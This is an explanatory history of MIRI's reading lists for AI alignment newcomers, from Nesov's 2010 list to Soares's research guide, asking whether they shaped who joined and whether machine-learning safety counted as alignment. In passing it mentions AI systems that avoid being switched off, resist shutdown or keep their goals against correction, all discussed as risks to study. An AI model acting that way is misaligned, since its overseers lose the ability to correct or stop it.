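# The mathematics reading lists given to early AI alignment newcomers, and how they shaped who joined and what counted as alignment

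## MIRI, its newcomers and the two claims to be tested

From about 2010 to 2018, people who wanted to work on the safety of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) often began with a long series of essays on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and with lists of textbooks in logic, probability and decision theory (the formal study of how an agent should choose). The lists came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. The best known is Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which first appeared in November 2014. The question is whether this reading affected who entered the field and what they thought it was about.

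### A small institute and its forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. He soon came to think that future systems might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. In December 2012 it sold its name and its yearly public conference, and a month later it became MIRI. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), its core goal from early 2013 was to help create a research field on the technical side of getting good outcomes from highly general AI.

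MIRI was very small for such a goal, with one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014. Late that year, in a comment under his LessWrong post *MIRI research guide* (2014), Soares wrote that there were "only three full-time FAI researchers at MIRI right now" (FAI, or Friendly AI, was MIRI's older name for its subject). The three were Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Soares himself. Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, counted six by the end of 2015. Contributions came to $1,237,557 in 2014 and $1,584,109 in 2015. Soares (2015) reported that 263 donors gave $631,957 of the 2015 total in a single summer drive.

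Beyond the staff, a wider group of people studied the material in their own time. MIRIx, a programme of local groups for mathematicians and computer scientists, had 14 active groups by March 2015, and about 85 people had attended at least one of its workshops. Claims that the route shaped "the field" in these years therefore concern dozens of people, perhaps a few hundred. With so few people, a handful of hires who would have come anyway can look like a trend.

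LessWrong supplied many of the readers. Yudkowsky launched the site in February 2009, and its common reading was the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning and AI. Soares posted a copy of his guide there. One commenter, new to the site, had found MIRI's earlier course list and was working through the Sequences alongside a discrete-mathematics textbook. Another was a quarter of the way through a discrete-mathematics textbook too, and the two agreed to talk privately about a joint study schedule. Their exchange illustrates the route from LessWrong to MIRI's mathematics reading, but two commenters are too few to tell how many others took it.

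### Why there were few other ways in

Other organisations shared MIRI's concern. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience. Cambridge had its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Future of Life Institute started in March 2014. By MIRI's account, these organisations did most of the outreach to the public, grantmakers and policymakers, while MIRI defined open technical problems and tried to solve them. The Oxford institute also produced some technical work, but a student who wanted to do such work had few places to apply besides MIRI. Universities had barely begun to receive money earmarked for the subject. Muehlhauser (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, reported that Eric Horvitz had given initial funding to a hundred-year Stanford programme on the social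 effects of AI. Two of its 18 example research areas matched MIRI's subject, but no start date was given for work on either.

MIRI also had trouble publishing its papers. In June 2015 Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Soares wrote that the work had looked "fairly kooky" to outsiders until the previous year, and that several journals had rejected MIRI papers because of their "weird AI motivation".

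In the guide, Soares describes two usual paths to a job at MIRI: attending a workshop and getting to know the staff, or making progress on an open problem alone and sending in the result. Both paths favoured people who could already do the mathematics or teach it to themselves.

How few alternatives to MIRI there were depends partly on what counts as work on Friendly AI. In June 2015 a reader asked whether anyone outside MIRI worked directly on it, and Soares replied that this depended on what the term meant. He said others would soon be at work, once the Future of Life Institute's grants came through, if it included confining an AI so that it cannot act on the world or making machine-learning algorithms easier to inspect. But he knew of nobody else working towards a theoretical understanding of highly reliable advanced agents. Soares was speaking for MIRI, which had drawn up this narrower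 definition, and the definition itself made MIRI nearly the only way into the field.

### What the terms mean

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. MIRI previously used the term *Friendly AI*, meaning a very capable AI that reliably benefits humanity. Soares recalled that MIRI switched to "alignment" after consulting Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who suggested the word. Its scope was loose from the start. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* includes a passage from the agenda in which reliable and error-tolerant designs do good only if they are also "aligned with human interests", which makes alignment one requirement among several. A few months later, Soares was using "AI alignment" for the entire problem.

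*Agent foundations* is MIRI's mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making agents. In one of its problems, the only thing anyone values is diamond, meaning carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and an AI represents the world as a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer program. The AI has to work out how much diamond the model contains, but the model consists of symbols and states, and nobody has a general method for finding carbon atoms in it. A fix for one model may fail with the next. Following a paper by De Blanc, Soares imagines an AI with a hard-coded recogniser for carbon atoms. When the AI learns nuclear physics, its new model contains protons and neutrons where the old one had atoms. The recogniser now finds no carbon, and the AI may go looking for the "true carbon" it has lost. Soares wrote in 2015 that even with unlimited computing power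 he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued diamond.

*Machine-learning safety* is work on making systems that learn from data behave as intended, usually by experimenting on them. The guide gives an example in which someone trains a system on many outcomes full of happy people, labelled "good", and many full of sad people, labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that people like human-shaped things that smile, and the system may then build tiny animatronic figures with happy faces. The training data do not rule this out, because they include no smiling automata labelled "bad".

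An experimenter could train a small image classifier this way and measure which rule it had learned. Soares treats the case as a theoretical question about how a learner should detect what its data give no information about, and ask its operators about that without spending weeks on trivial questions. The two kinds of research can share a worry and differ largely in method, which helps explain how two people could agree about the danger and still disagree over whose work addresses it.

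### Dates, and why a document of 2014 is "the 2015 guide"

Most of the dates below come from MIRI's own records. Those for 2011 and 2018 come from *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology that needs some care. It dates the launch of MIRI's research forum to 2014, whereas Malo gives 2015, and it puts MIRI's change of name a year early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
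| By 2010 | Yudkowsky has written the Sequences; LessWrong is a year old |
| 2011 | Luke Muehlhauser becomes executive director of the Singularity Institute |
| January 2013 | The institute becomes MIRI; Louie Helm publishes the course list |
| April 2014 | Fallenstein and Soares join as full-time researchers |
| November 2014 | MIRI publishes the research guide |
| March 2015 | MIRI releases the Sequences as a book |
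| June 2015 | Soares becomes executive director |
| Summer 2015 | MIRI holds six workshops and a three-week fellows programme |
| 2016 | MIRI adds a second research agenda, on machine learning |
| 2018 | MIRI stops publishing much of its research by default |
| March 2019 | A new note on the guide recommends other starting points |
| June 2022 | A further note sends newcomers to resources and people outside MIRI |

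MIRI announced the guide on 6 November 2014 as a replacement for Helm's course list and promised regular updates (MIRI, 2014). The main update came the next year, and Malo lists the guide among the pages that MIRI "revamped" in 2015. According to the notes of 2019 and 2022, the guide has been only lightly updated since then, so the version on MIRI's website is essentially the 2015 one.

The versions differ in small ways. In the 2014 copy on LessWrong, as a commenter quoted it, "many" people expected to have to abandon a standard theory of rational preference "in order to construct Friendly agents". MIRI's website has "some" instead of "many", and "reliable intelligent agents" instead of "Friendly agents". The website is therefore fair evidence of what newcomers read from 2015 onwards, but weaker evidence of what the first readers saw.

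### The two claims, and three histories that would look alike

The claim about who joined is that the route of LessWrong essays followed by textbooks drew in or kept people who were already mathematically minded, more than another introduction to the subject would have. Counting the mathematicians at MIRI cannot establish this, because MIRI also recruited mathematicians directly. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), the 2015 fellows programme existed to help "computer scientists and mathematicians" contribute to alignment research. Reading lists may have had no influence on the people who came through that programme.

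The claim about what counted as alignment is that the route led many of those who followed it to regard machine-learning safety as not really alignment. This is a strong causal claim. Someone who thinks experiments on trained systems are a genuine attempt at alignment, but expects them to fail, is not evidence for it.

Soares took something like the milder position in 2014. When pressed on why the guide left out modern AI, he replied in the comments under *MIRI research guide* that other approaches would "of course" make more use of it, that MIRI had too few people to try them all, and that he would not discourage anyone from a different direction. Two years later Malo explained that MIRI had put "Agent Foundations" in the title of its main agenda to make clear that this was one approach to alignment among others. As an example of another, he gave a machine learning agenda by Jessica Taylor,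 a MIRI researcher. These remarks are good evidence that MIRI did not teach the strong view as official doctrine, but poor evidence of what readers absorbed, since a student who spends a year on logic textbooks may draw conclusions about the boundaries of a subject that the teacher never stated.

Suppose people who took the route turn out to be unusually mathematical and unusually dismissive of machine-learning safety. This could be a *selection effect*, in which people who enjoyed proofs kept working through the textbooks, the rest drifted away, and nobody changed their mind. It could be a *teaching effect*, in which the reading changed what people took alignment to be. Or there could be a *common cause*. People who were already convinced that safe AI was a mathematical problem would have chosen this list over other reading, and would have discounted machine-learning work whether or not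 they read anything on the list. The same conviction among MIRI's staff could explain both the list they wrote and the people they hired.

Readers of the LessWrong copy argued over part of this at the time. One noted how many mathematicians MIRI had and compared it to a company full of C# programmers, where there will be plenty of advice to work in C#. Another replied that the causation ran the other way, and that MIRI had advertised for mathematicians because the work needed mathematics. Either account could be true even if the list changed nobody.

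| Explanation | Recruit's background | View of machine-learning safety before reading | View after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Stronger in mathematics than those who gave up | No different from that of other mathematically minded people | Unchanged |
| Teaching effect | Any, including programming and machine learning | Open, or no opinion | Narrower: it no longer counts as alignment |
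| Common cause | Often mathematical, but need not be | Already outside the real problem | Unchanged |

Selection, teaching and earlier conviction can operate together, even in one person. To separate them, one could compare mathematicians who read the list with equally able mathematicians who came to AI safety another way. If selection were the only cause, the two groups would hold the same opinions throughout. If the reading taught people, the groups would start out alike and then diverge. If an earlier conviction was responsible, they would differ before anyone began the reading. Testimony about what people believed beforehand is therefore much more useful than testimony about what they believe now. It is probably also much rarer, since few people write down what they think alignment is before they have read about it.

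Newcomers usually read the essays before the textbooks, which complicates the test. Someone who was already sure that the problem was mathematical when they reached the list counts as a case of common cause if we consider only the list. But they may have become sure by reading LessWrong a year earlier, and in that case the reading route did teach them that view.

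## What newcomers read first on LessWrong

Newcomers usually read works with little mathematics before the textbooks. They started with the Sequences and a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky wrote to teach the same habits of reasoning. From 2014, they usually read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as well.

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said he wrote the essays after spending a few years failing to get other people involved in work on self-improving AI. He wanted to explain the basics that people needed before they could follow the advanced arguments. Since then, he said, the institute had grown faster and attracted "more interesting people". If he was right, the essays were already bringing people in before MIRI had published any list of courses.

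### Reading that MIRI took for granted

Soares put the non-mathematical books at the very end of the research guide. He writes there that he largely assumes readers already agree with MIRI's mission, and he sends anyone who wonders why the subject is urgent to *Superintelligence*. He then lists *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 book of the Sequences, for the philosophy and cognitive science behind MIRI's view of AI. In the 2014 copy on LessWrong, he had listed the essays themselves and marked *Superintelligence* as the most important item.

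He was franker in the preface to that copy, where he said he had written the guide for people "already extending us significant charity", not to justify MIRI's choice of problems. MIRI was still writing the papers that would do that. So the guide probably convinced few newcomers that the approach was right.

The 2013 course list included the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* among the textbooks. Soares dropped it, and a commenter under the LessWrong copy explained that the introduction to the forthcoming book of the Sequences would recommend it instead, along with a textbook on the psychology of decisions. In the novel, Harry is raised by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment. The story has little to do with AI, so it could have affected who came to LessWrong much more than what they thought alignment was.

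*Superintelligence* is directly about AI. Two of its main ideas come from Bostrom's earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which Soares cites in the guide's section on basic mathematics. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals will have reason to take some of the same steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Soares cites the orthogonality thesis as a reason to expect that AI systems will not learn human values by default.

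### Goals, minds and what counts as understanding

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about goals. In the 2011 interview, he said that people ask what AIs will do as if AIs were a single foreign tribe. He asked readers to picture instead a huge space of possible minds, with all human minds inside one small dot. Most minds outside the dot would want things that no human wants.

Yudkowsky also argued that a capable AI would not correct its own goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he knew what it did, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. For the same reason, an AI that can rewrite itself would keep whatever goals it has. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not turn this into a proof, because the standard mathematics of decision-making breaks down when an agent considers rewriting the part of itself that does the rewriting.

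Yudkowsky's argument gave readers who accepted it as much reason to study trained systems as hand-written ones, because the goals of a trained system could be just as alien.

His idea of what it means to understand something leans much more towards mathematics. Yudkowsky, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. In one of the Sequences he shows what he thinks real understanding looks like, using the word "evidence". To say that evidence is an observation that justifies a belief is to go round in a circle, since "justifies" is as obscure as "evidence". Bayes's theorem, he writes, is substantial progress. In the form he uses, it is

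P(H|E) / P(¬H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

The odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A machine can apply this rule without any concept of justification. Suppose that one coin in a bag of ten has two heads. The odds of drawing it at random are 1 to 9. The two-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary coin does so half the time, so if the drawn coin lands heads, the odds that it is the two-headed one are multiplied by 2 and become 2 to 9.

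Yudkowsky calls the theorem only a first step, because it leaves open where hypotheses come from. But readers can learn from the example to ask whether mathematics could replace other vague words. Someone who asked this about "an AI that wants what we want" would look for a definition or a theorem before an experiment. That habit probably did more to prepare readers for MIRI's textbooks than anything Yudkowsky wrote about particular kinds of AI.

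### The 2008 essays on neural networks

In November and December 2008, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky published several essays that dealt with neural networks on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson wrote. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples.

The first, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, dates from 17 November. "Connectionist" is an older word for work on neural networks, and logical AI stores facts as sentences and derives new ones from them. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, reposted the essay with a summary from LessWrong's wiki that described the two as different designs out of many possible ones. Yudkowsky objected to how neural networks were marketed. Researchers had argued that neural networks must be the answer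 because logical systems had failed to produce real AI, and he replied that one method's failures, however many, don't show which other method will succeed.

The essay also briefly explains how neural networks learn. The perceptron, from 1957, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total. When the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights to move the total towards the right answer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that a perceptron cannot learn "exclusive or", which is yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

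Algebra shows why. The machine computes the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where each input x is 1 if on and 0 if off, and b is a constant. It answers yes if the total is above zero. To answer yes when only one input is on, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. To answer no when both are off, it needs b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero. The machine therefore answers yes when both inputs are on, although the correct answer is no.

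Extra layers do not help if each one only multiplies and adds, because a chain of such steps is equivalent to a single one. More complicated layers do help, but for years nobody knew how to train them. Backpropagation solved this problem. It works backwards from the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and then shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

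Yudkowsky thought this so obvious in hindsight that he would have guessed it took three days at most to find. By his count, it took 17 years. He used the delay to attack people who said that a theory of Friendly AI could wait because AI was 30 years away. If such simple mathematics took 17 years, much harder mathematics might need all 30. This argument for starting on the theory early would hold even if neural networks were certain to succeed.

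Yudkowsky conceded a good deal to neural networks in the essay. He wrote that backpropagation works well on a wide class of real problems and involves deeper mathematics than a syllogism about Socrates. He even thought a network easier to analyse than a logical program, because more of the work happens inside the computer, where he could look at it. He drew no conclusion from the 30 years that networks had gone without producing real AI. He did tell a critic in the comments that he was "no fan of neurons", but he was much harsher about traditional logical AI, which he did not expect to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon.

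Three weeks later, Yudkowsky (2008) took a stricter position in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He recalled a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how your AI works is bad. He said that even if someone could build an AI without understanding it, they could not predict that anything good would come of it.

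He then listed five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence:

- run the best neural-network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain;
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet;
- type in a huge number of common-sense facts;
- copy a human brain in detail;
- evolve an AI by simulated natural selection.

He granted that the belief behind these plans was "not necessarily false", and that the last two would eventually work, given enough time and resources. He did not say the same of the neural networks, though he did not say outright that they would fail. He objected mainly to the habits of thought that such plans encourage. He compared the researchers to alchemists who collected recipes and did not know that they were missing chemistry.

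Hanson replied in the comments that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often such insights arrive. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, put the essay up for a second discussion on LessWrong, which drew one comment. The commenter objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that beat the alternatives even though nobody understands them, and that Yudkowsky was presenting a preference as a certainty.

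### How the argument has aged

In his essays, Yudkowsky makes two claims that are easy to confuse. He predicts that people will struggle to build a capable AI without a theory of intelligence. He also warns that if they do build it without one, they will have no good reason to expect it to be safe.

The forecast did badly, because large neural networks became the leading way to build AI and the people who train them lack the kind of theory Yudkowsky wanted. They understand the mathematics of the training procedure well enough, but they cannot tell from the finished weights how the system arrives at its answers. *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a LessWrong post of December 2023, complains that the public imagines a human programmer behind each thing ChatGPT can do. In biology, too, learned systems had greatly improved predictions about DNA and protein sequences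 by 2025, although people often could not follow the patterns behind them. Researchers had begun to recover some of those patterns with interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a trained network.

LessWrong readers have since argued over how to judge the 2008 essays. Yudkowsky's defenders say that he attacked bad reasons for believing in neural networks, chiefly their resemblance to the brain, and never predicted that they would fail. His critics say that nobody who expected networks to succeed would have written those essays. The wording mostly supports the defenders, but the critics are right about the impression an ordinary reader would have got. One critic responded to Yudkowsky's remark that building a flying machine requires a concept of aerodynamic lift by citing the Montgolfier brothers, whose balloons flew even though they thought the lift came from smoke rather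 than heat.

The predictions of Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky at the time, were not obviously better. In December 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. He wanted AI projects to build up and share a large stock of knowledge. Today's systems absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge, but they get it from training data, which is closer to the approach he dismissed.

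The warning has lasted better, and the success of neural networks has made it more pressing. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a 2025 podcast episode, Newport introduces Yudkowsky as a long-standing critic of AI who had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Newport was arguing against an interview Yudkowsky had given about how afraid people should be. Their dispute didn't require either of them to believe that AI needs a theory of intelligence first.

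### Whether this reading turned people against machine learning

A reader in 2011 who believed the forecast that neural networks would not lead to very capable AI had a simple reason to ignore machine-learning safety, since that work was on the wrong kind of system.

The warning is less one-sided because it supports two responses. If opaque systems are dangerous, researchers can build AI in some other way, which Yudkowsky preferred in 2008, or find out what goes on inside the opaque systems, which is machine-learning safety. In 2011 nobody could be sure which method of building AI would succeed, and the first response still looked possible. As neural networks improved, the first response became harder to believe in, and a reader of the same essay could then turn to the second. Two people who took the warning seriously but read it six years apart might reasonably have ended up in different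 kinds of research.

None of these essays defines what counts as alignment, a term that MIRI had not yet adopted. The closest is *Failure By Affective Analogy*, from November 2008, in which Yudkowsky says that a designer should ask whether they are "forced to believe the AI will be Friendly". Experiments on a trained system cannot meet that standard, because they only show how it behaved in the cases somebody tried. But the standard describes what a finished design must achieve, not what counts as working towards one. A reader who concluded from it that such experiments are not alignment work would also have to exclude the work of MIRI's own researchers, who could not meet the standard in 2014 either.

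The essays may also have made readers slower to change their minds when machine-learning researchers disagreed with them. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls his quarrel with the admirer of neural networks "a clash of cultures" and says he had heard parts of the same conversation from professionals. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, written at about the same time, he lists an outlook inherited from a profession among the possible hidden sources of a long disagreement. He adds that the profession may have good reason for that outlook and that both sides should examine themselves. A reader who forgot those qualifications could have attributed any expert's disagreement to the expert's profession.

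There is little direct evidence of what readers took away. The 2012 repost of *Logical or Connectionist AI?* drew no comments. One early reader, a blogger who credited Yudkowsky with most of his ideas, wrote in *How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?* (2008) that building AI, which he had tried himself, was really difficult but not inherently mysterious. He seems to have come away mainly with confidence that people could understand the problem. That confidence would make someone more willing to open a logic textbook, but it wouldn't necessarily lower their opinion of machine learning.

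### The mathematics a LessWrong reader needed

In 2010 a LessWrong user posted a list of all the background knowledge that a reader of the site might need, and was still updating it that October. The user assumed that readers had more than an elementary education but less than a secondary one, and expected free online lessons to prepare them to begin the Sequences.

| Subject | Examples from the list | How necessary, according to the compiler |
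|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Khan Academy videos, tutorials on Bayes's theorem | The place to start |
| Logic | First-order logic, non-classical logic, Gödel's theorems | No separate advice |
| Programming | Python, Haskell | Not mandatory, beyond reading simple pseudo-code |
| Machine learning | Three links to guides and free textbooks | Not essential, but valuable for anyone with more than a superficial interest in AI |
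| Further reading | Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), evolution, linguistics | Not essential, but sometimes needed to comment usefully |

The low starting point suggests that LessWrong did not shut out people without mathematics. A teenager could begin, and the compiler added links on complex numbers only because Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics use them. If there was any selection, it came at a more advanced level, where readers who wanted to join the discussions about AI were told to have at least a rough grasp of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, and of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Readers who enjoyed these subjects had more to talk about on the site and were already partly prepared for MIRI's textbooks.

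The list treated both machine learning and programming as optional, so this is weak evidence of a particular prejudice against machine learning. The compiler also hadn't thought much about what MIRI's researchers would need. The list had only two Wikipedia articles on game theory, the study of how agents choose when the outcome depends on one another's choices, and the compiler wondered whether anyone needed the subject for LessWrong. Four years later, Soares recommended a whole textbook on game theory, although he admitted that he had not read it.

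## How the reading lists changed from 2010 to 2022

Between 2010 and 2022, newcomers to MIRI's subject had three main reading lists. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor working on decision theory, wrote the first. Helm's course list came next, and then Soares's research guide, which MIRI revised several times. Each is good evidence of what its author wanted people to study at the time.

The lists are much weaker evidence of what anyone read. Even a researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 later admitted reading almost none of the books in the guide. On Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, one user's copy of Soares's list shows 21,378 ratings for *Superintelligence* and 15 for *The Logic of Provability*, a textbook by George Boolos. The gap suggests that few people worked through the more specialised mathematics, although popular books usually collect more ratings than textbooks and many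 readers never rate anything.

### The lists in numbers

| List | Logic and set theory | Probability and statistics | Decision and game theory | Computer science | Machine learning and AI | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, 2010 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Helm, January 2013 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| Soares, November 2014 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 18 |
| Soares, mid-2015 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
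| Soares, 2019 and 2022 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 21 |

The table counts books recommended for study. It leaves out papers, theses, blog posts and online courses, as well as books that an author mentions only as a supplement or an alternative. The Sequences always count as one book. Helm arranged his recommendations by subject, so his list has one entry for each of his 22 subjects and one for each of the five books he recommended separately. "Other" covers psychology, books about why the work matters, and the remaining mathematics, such as topology and linear algebra. The mid-2015 row is the 2019 list with MIRI's intervening changes undone.

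Some of the sorting is debatable. Type theory, a formal system used both in programming languages and as a foundation for mathematics, is under computer science here. Moving it to logic would give Soares's list five logic books instead of four, but either way the number of logic books hardly changed in twelve years. The big changes were in computer science, which grew and then shrank, and in machine learning and AI, which went from zero entries to three, then zero, then two.

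### Nesov's list

Nesov published *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* on LessWrong in 2010. He wrote it for people with a "rusty technical background", which he said described him a year earlier. He thought mathematics was the most relevant tool because it teaches people to work with precise ideas. His ten mathematics books start with an elementary introduction to category theory, which studies what different mathematical structures have in common, and end with advanced textbooks on set theory and logic. For decision theory, he recommended Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, a draft paper by Yudkowsky and 13 LessWrong posts.

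One commenter objected that none of this mentioned existing AI research, and asked whether the mathematics had ever helped with practical problems such as computer vision. Nesov replied that the main mystery was how to define the AI's goal, and that efficient methods could wait until somebody had solved it. The commenter then suggested working out how an AI could learn a model of human behaviour and predict how people would feel in a given situation. Nesov answered that predicting feelings "doesn't contribute to the project of FAI at all", because nobody had any technical understanding of what people want.

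That exchange supports the second claim more directly than a list of titles could. Nesov, who recommended the textbooks, told a newcomer that an approach based on learning about people was outside the subject. But he was speaking only for himself, and the newcomer was not persuaded and kept arguing.

Nesov said he could not promise that "this truckload of textbooks" would get results. He kept going, he said, because he knew how to read textbooks but not how to make progress on Friendly AI. In November 2011 he added a note that he no longer endorsed the list's scope, its emphasis or some of its entries. A commenter on Helm's list nevertheless recommended Nesov's as a companion.

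### Helm's course list

Helm's list was more than twice as long as Nesov's and much broader. He wanted newcomers to study cognitive science, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing and parallel computing, as well as logic and probability. He also gave the numbers of matching university courses, so a student could use the list to choose classes.

Helm listed machine learning and AI as his seventeenth and eighteenth subjects. He wrote that mainstream AI had many useful techniques but no general algorithm for intelligence, and so "we're gonna have to go back to mathematics". His next subject was Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what a formal system can prove. A student who followed the list would have learned some machine learning, but also learned to see it as a step toward logic. The three entries in the table therefore make the list look friendlier to machine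 learning than it was.

Helm's advice on mathematics was similar. He recommended discrete mathematics, which deals with separate objects and steps, and complained that most engineers waste their studies on calculus and other continuous mathematics. Backpropagation uses calculus, so anyone who took this advice would have found neural networks harder to follow. But he also recommended linear algebra and mentioned its use in machine learning.

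Helm left out most university courses in philosophy and psychology because he thought they were badly wrong, and said that he and Muehlhauser were sad to have to send people to a blog instead. Game theory appears only in his last line, among other things to look into, but has its own textbook in the next list. Helm's last line also includes deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and decision theory, though he separately recommended *Good and Real* as a thoughtful book on decision theory.

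At least one textbook on the list was deliberately hard. The person who suggested it assumed that most readers would be geniuses, who would gain more from a harder book in the long run. A commenter guessed that even very clever people learn more if they start with an easier text. If so, the list may have put off people who could have done the mathematics with a gentler introduction.

### What Soares cut in 2014

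Helm's list was out of date by 2014. When a reader asked whether to take it seriously, Soares said it needed fixing and suggested a short book on set theory, followed by one on computability and logic. His November 2014 guide begins with those two subjects.

He removed algorithms, numerical analysis, functional programming, quantum computing, parallel computing, machine learning and AI. By then the course list's machine-learning textbook was one by Kevin Murphy, which also appears in the *AI safety syllabus*, a reading list from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

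One reader noticed that the list no longer included any book on AI and asked whether MIRI had changed its mind about what was useful. Soares said the two lists mostly had different aims. He thought Helm had included anything that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI, before MIRI turned to specific technical questions. His own test was whether a subject was "directly necessary" for understanding MIRI's research at the time. He wrote that knowing what modern AI could do was nice but had little bearing on MIRI's open problems.

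This is a reason to leave machine learning off MIRI's syllabus, but it doesn't imply that machine-learning safety falls outside alignment. A newcomer could easily have missed the difference, because the 2014 guide opened by saying that "Friendly AI theory currently isn't about implementation", which describes the whole subject rather than MIRI's part of it. In the version now on MIRI's website, Soares describes "MIRI's current research program" and explains that it looks more like pure mathematics than practical machine learning. Someone who began in late 2014 therefore read a broader claim than someone who began a few years later.

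The guide's papers and blog posts, which the table leaves out, were as theoretical as the textbooks, and none reported an experiment on a trained system. Soares grouped them under six research topics, such as how an AI should reason about facts it has not had time to work out, and how to build an AI that does not resist being switched off. Anyone who read only what the guide recommended would have had no example of machine-learning safety to judge.

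### The core books

Eight of the 18 books in the 2014 guide were for learning the basics or starting on a research topic. Soares put another seven under "Other tools" and said they were useful but unnecessary for understanding MIRI's research. The last three were about the mission.

| Subject | Book in November 2014 | Chapters set | Later replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Halmos, *Naive Set Theory* | No limit | None |
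| Computability and logic | Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey, *Computability and Logic* | 1–18 (in the later version) | None |
| Probability | Jaynes, *Probability Theory* | 1–4 | None |
| Probabilistic inference | Koller and Friedman, *Probabilistic Graphical Models* | 3–5 and 9 | Pearl, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, 1–5 |
| First-order logic | Chang and Keisler, *Model Theory* | 1–2 | Enderton, *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* |
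| Decision theory | Peterson, *An Introduction to Decision Theory* | No limit | None |
| Game theory | Tadelis, *Game Theory* | No limit | None |
| Provability logic | Boolos, *The Logic of Provability* | 1–5, and 6–9 for enthusiasts | None |

Half of these are on logic or set theory, a much larger share than in the guide as a whole. A student who read only what they needed would therefore have had a more mathematical education than the totals suggest.

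Soares assigned the chapters in Koller and Friedman's book that cover how to represent probabilities and calculate with them, but left out the later ones on learning a model from data. The book as a whole could arguably count as machine learning, since many universities teach the subject from it.

Several of the books had been in circulation for years. Nesov's list included Halmos, Enderton and James Munkres's *Topology*, which became an optional book in the guide. All three are standard textbooks, so the overlap doesn't show that Soares took them from Nesov.

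Soares knew some of the other books from his own attempt to work through Helm's list, which he credited with starting him towards a job at MIRI. In his *Book Review* of *Naive Set Theory*, he calls it a tiny book of about 100 pages, dense but not difficult. His *Book Review* of *Computability and Logic* records that he put *Model Theory* down partway through and picked up *Computability and Logic* instead. That book wasn't on Helm's list, but Muehlhauser had recommended it to him as a way to learn provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. Soares thought the book was wonderful but not very useful to him personally. He chose it as the second textbook in the guide, where newcomers would not have learned that he had found little use for it.

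### How much reading the guide asked for

The guide required much less reading than its list of titles suggests, because it assigned only certain chapters of some books. In 2014, Soares asked for only two chapters of *Model Theory*. He told a reader that the textbook was "rather brutal" and that an introduction to logic would teach the same material more easily. By mid-2015, Enderton's introduction to logic had replaced it. This change made the list less of an obstacle to people who were willing to learn mathematics but had little experience of it.

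The guide was also meant for beginners. Soares wrote it for students who wanted to become MIRI researchers and for professionals from other fields. On the website, he tells AI professionals and experienced mathematicians to consider skipping to MIRI's publications. If many of MIRI's recruits were mathematicians, some of them may never have needed the list.

Soares warned readers not to treat the guide as a course to complete. "Please do not grind away for the sake of grinding away," he wrote. He told them to skip what they already knew, switch topics if they got bored, and replace or drop any textbook they disliked. He advised learning the basics and then choosing a single research topic.

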